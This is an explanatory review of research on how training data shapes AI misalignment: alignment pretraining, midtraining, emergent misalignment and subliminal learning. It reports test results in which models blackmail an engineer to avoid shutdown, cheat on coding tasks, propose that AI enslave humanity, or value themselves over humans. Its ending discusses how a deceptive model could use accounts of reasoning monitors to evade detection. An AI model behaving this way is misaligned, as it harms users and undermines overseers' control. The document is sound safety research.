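Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether such text affects behaviour. Their baseline was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model with a new midtraining phase. For a filtered version, they removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest.

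Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus extra documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and film summaries.

To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor, and can make it either share its developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting them. Random answers would give 50%.

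The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which Claude had based mainly on articles. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. All the figures below are for models told they are an AI.

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
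| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate on article questions from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples instead of filtering lowered it to 9%, even though the model still read all the text that the filter would have removed. Doing both brought only a small further gain, which nearly vanished after post-training.

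The rise from 45% to 51% is weaker evidence that bad examples do harm. Random answers would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had little preference either way. The rate on textbook questions also did not rise. The effect was clearer when the team added the bad examples only in the last 1% of training, which raised the rate on article questions to over 73%. Adding good examples at the same point lowered it to below 1%.

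These rates are very low partly because the team created about 2,800 good documents for each article question, so the model had in effect read the answers many times. The textbook questions are a better test, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, and they cover similar worries. The effect was much smaller when the team used fiction about kindly AIs, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion.

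### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. On article questions, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples shrank only from 36 to 29 percentage points. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with good examples.

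The model that had read bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. The team suggests that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learnt to recognise it clearly. If so, filtering can remove text that would have helped post-training. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 47%, slightly worse than the unfiltered model's.

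The team could afford only one training run for each condition, and it tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is far simpler than acting over many steps. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users. Good examples in pretraining may not be necessary. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, more capable models of about the same size, were trained without the team's documents and chose badly on only 13% and 14% of the article questions.

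### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same number of tokens of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

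On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, including tests of deception and blackmail, the version trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehaviour of either kind might help a model learn good conduct later, but notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

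Anthropic had better results with a different kind of text. In one of its fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces this mainly to the pretrained model, because safety training at the time covered conversations but not tasks involving tools. The company wrote on X that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Its experiments support the claim about the pretrained model more strongly than the claim about internet text, because they did not isolate fiction as the cause, as Silicon Canals points out.

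Anthropic then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents were unrelated to the test scenario. In a smaller model, similar gains lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The reasons given in the training data also mattered. Examples that only showed the model refusing to misbehave lowered the rate of bad actions from 22% to 15%, but examples that also included its ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%. OpenAI's documents also explained the AI's choices, so the difference between the two companies' results may have more to do with the later safety training or the range of the documents.

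Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can undo such effects. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples could not show which motive to follow. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained version of the largest model (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time, while the profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time.

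The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. Yet in conversation, the altered charter model still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the profitable ship.

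Two models with the same knowledge of the rules thus acted very differently because of 164 training examples. This is strong evidence that data can shape behaviour when the facts are shared, but also suggests that text used in training before post-training matters mainly where post-training leaves the choice open. Even there, its effect was incomplete. Baines and colleagues found that when the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, earlier training on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%.

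### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of late training can also change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on examples of code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, where the original model gave none. In some answers, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

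Training on data other than code can also have this effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The effect largely disappears if the same flawed code is presented as material for a security course. The model learns to write the same code in both cases, but giving it to an unsuspecting user suggests a careless or malicious author, while writing it for a class suggests a teacher. The model apparently learns from the examples what kind of character it is supposed to be, as well as how to do the task.

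*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It found a few directions in a model's internal representations that existed before the narrow training and seem to correspond to a character. Blocking these directions during training lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without narrow training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity on questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards.

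If the bad character comes from pretraining, the pretraining corpus should affect how far it spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found such an effect in small models trained on an artificial world. When the pretraining data included few bad examples, the models gave about 20 bad answers on other tasks for every 100 on the task used for narrow training. When the data included more bad examples, they gave about 37. But Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so a model can apparently learn a good character and still be able to play a bad one.

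The size and cause of the effect are still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge and with the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some of the bad answers may come from a general loss of ability. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filtering, using an AI to find risky examples in real post-training data. Removing them improved models' multiple-choice answers in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

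### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove only what it can recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that do not mention it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that in one test students named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% otherwise. Misalignment could pass through harmless-looking data in the same way.

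The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model, for instance when both were versions of GPT-4.1. The mechanism is not fully understood, but a simplified calculation shows why the starting point could matter. Let *t* be the small change in parameters that made the teacher like owls, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jt*. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes a small step towards those outputs, reducing the squared error, its own parameters change in the direction *s* = *J*ᵀ*Jt*, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The inner product of the two changes is

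⟨*s*, *t*⟩ = ⟨*Jt*, *Jt*⟩

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's new preference for owls has affected the numbers at all, and the student then moves partly in the teacher's direction. A student that starts from different parameters has a different table *J*, so it isn't guaranteed to move towards a preference for owls.

Traits fail to pass between unrelated models, which suggests that the models differ internally in ways that broad similarity scores do not capture, since the same numbers should affect identical models in the same way. But this failure doesn't refute the Platonic representation hypothesis. Two networks can place all inputs at the same distances from one another and still use different parameters, for example because their internal features are in a different order. That difference alone may stop traits from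 passing between them.

Subliminal learning may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and then only with suitable settings and prompts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, but found that related traits tend to pass together in consistent groups. It also cites another route, in which someone passes on a trait by choosing which data to include. A filter that checks documents one at a time could miss this, because each document may be harmless.

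### The evidence that preferences converge

Some researchers have found signs that preferences, like representations, become more similar as models improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function, a scale of values that explained the choices. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such scale. Larger models' choices were more coherent, and the utilities of more capable models were more similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar uniformity in open-ended writing. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

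If models' preferences become more alike simply because the models become more capable, developers have less influence over those preferences than the experiments above suggest. However, language models also share much of their pretraining data, and their developers have similar ideas of which answers are helpful and should be rewarded. Even the research models in this section share material, since Tice and colleagues and Baines and colleagues both took their example conversations from the collection made for OLMo 3. If data shape behaviour, we would expect models trained on similar data to have similar preferences.

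Baines and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, because versions of the same model acquired opposite preferences from different documents. It also shows that a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to its actions, which matters for Mazeika and colleagues' results because they come from choices between described outcomes. A forced choice can also make a weak or accidental leaning look like a value. To show that capability drives the convergence, researchers would need to find it among models whose developers chose both pretraining and post-training data independently.

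Convergence would not necessarily be good news for safety either. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

### Knowing about misbehaviour and expecting it of oneself

One objection to filtering text about AI is that a capable model will learn about misbehaving AIs anyway. It could infer from text about employees deceiving their employers that an AI might do the same. It may also encounter the idea in a news report found through a search tool, or in a user's prompt. This objection is very plausible as a claim about knowledge, since the idea follows from so much else that people write.

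The reply is that knowing about a behaviour differs from expecting it of oneself. An accountant who investigates fraud knows how to commit it, but that doesn't make them a fraudster. Tice and colleagues' results support this distinction. Models trained on both the unfiltered web and the good examples chose the bad action much less often than the model trained without those examples, even though the good examples often described an AI considering a bad action and then rejecting it. The results with insecure code support it too, because models that had learnt to write the same flawed code behaved differently depending on the reason given in the examples for wanting it.

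The objection therefore gives reason to doubt that filtering can keep a model ignorant of misbehaviour, but not that training data can influence which behaviour it adopts. Adding good examples looks like a more promising way to influence behaviour than removing bad ones, although OpenAI's results leave it doubtful how much either affects how a strong model behaves in realistic tasks.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for filters: removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model that already had a motive to deceive could use these accounts to avoid detection. Without them, it might infer that someone reads its reasoning, but it would have a much harder time working out which phrases trigger an alarm.
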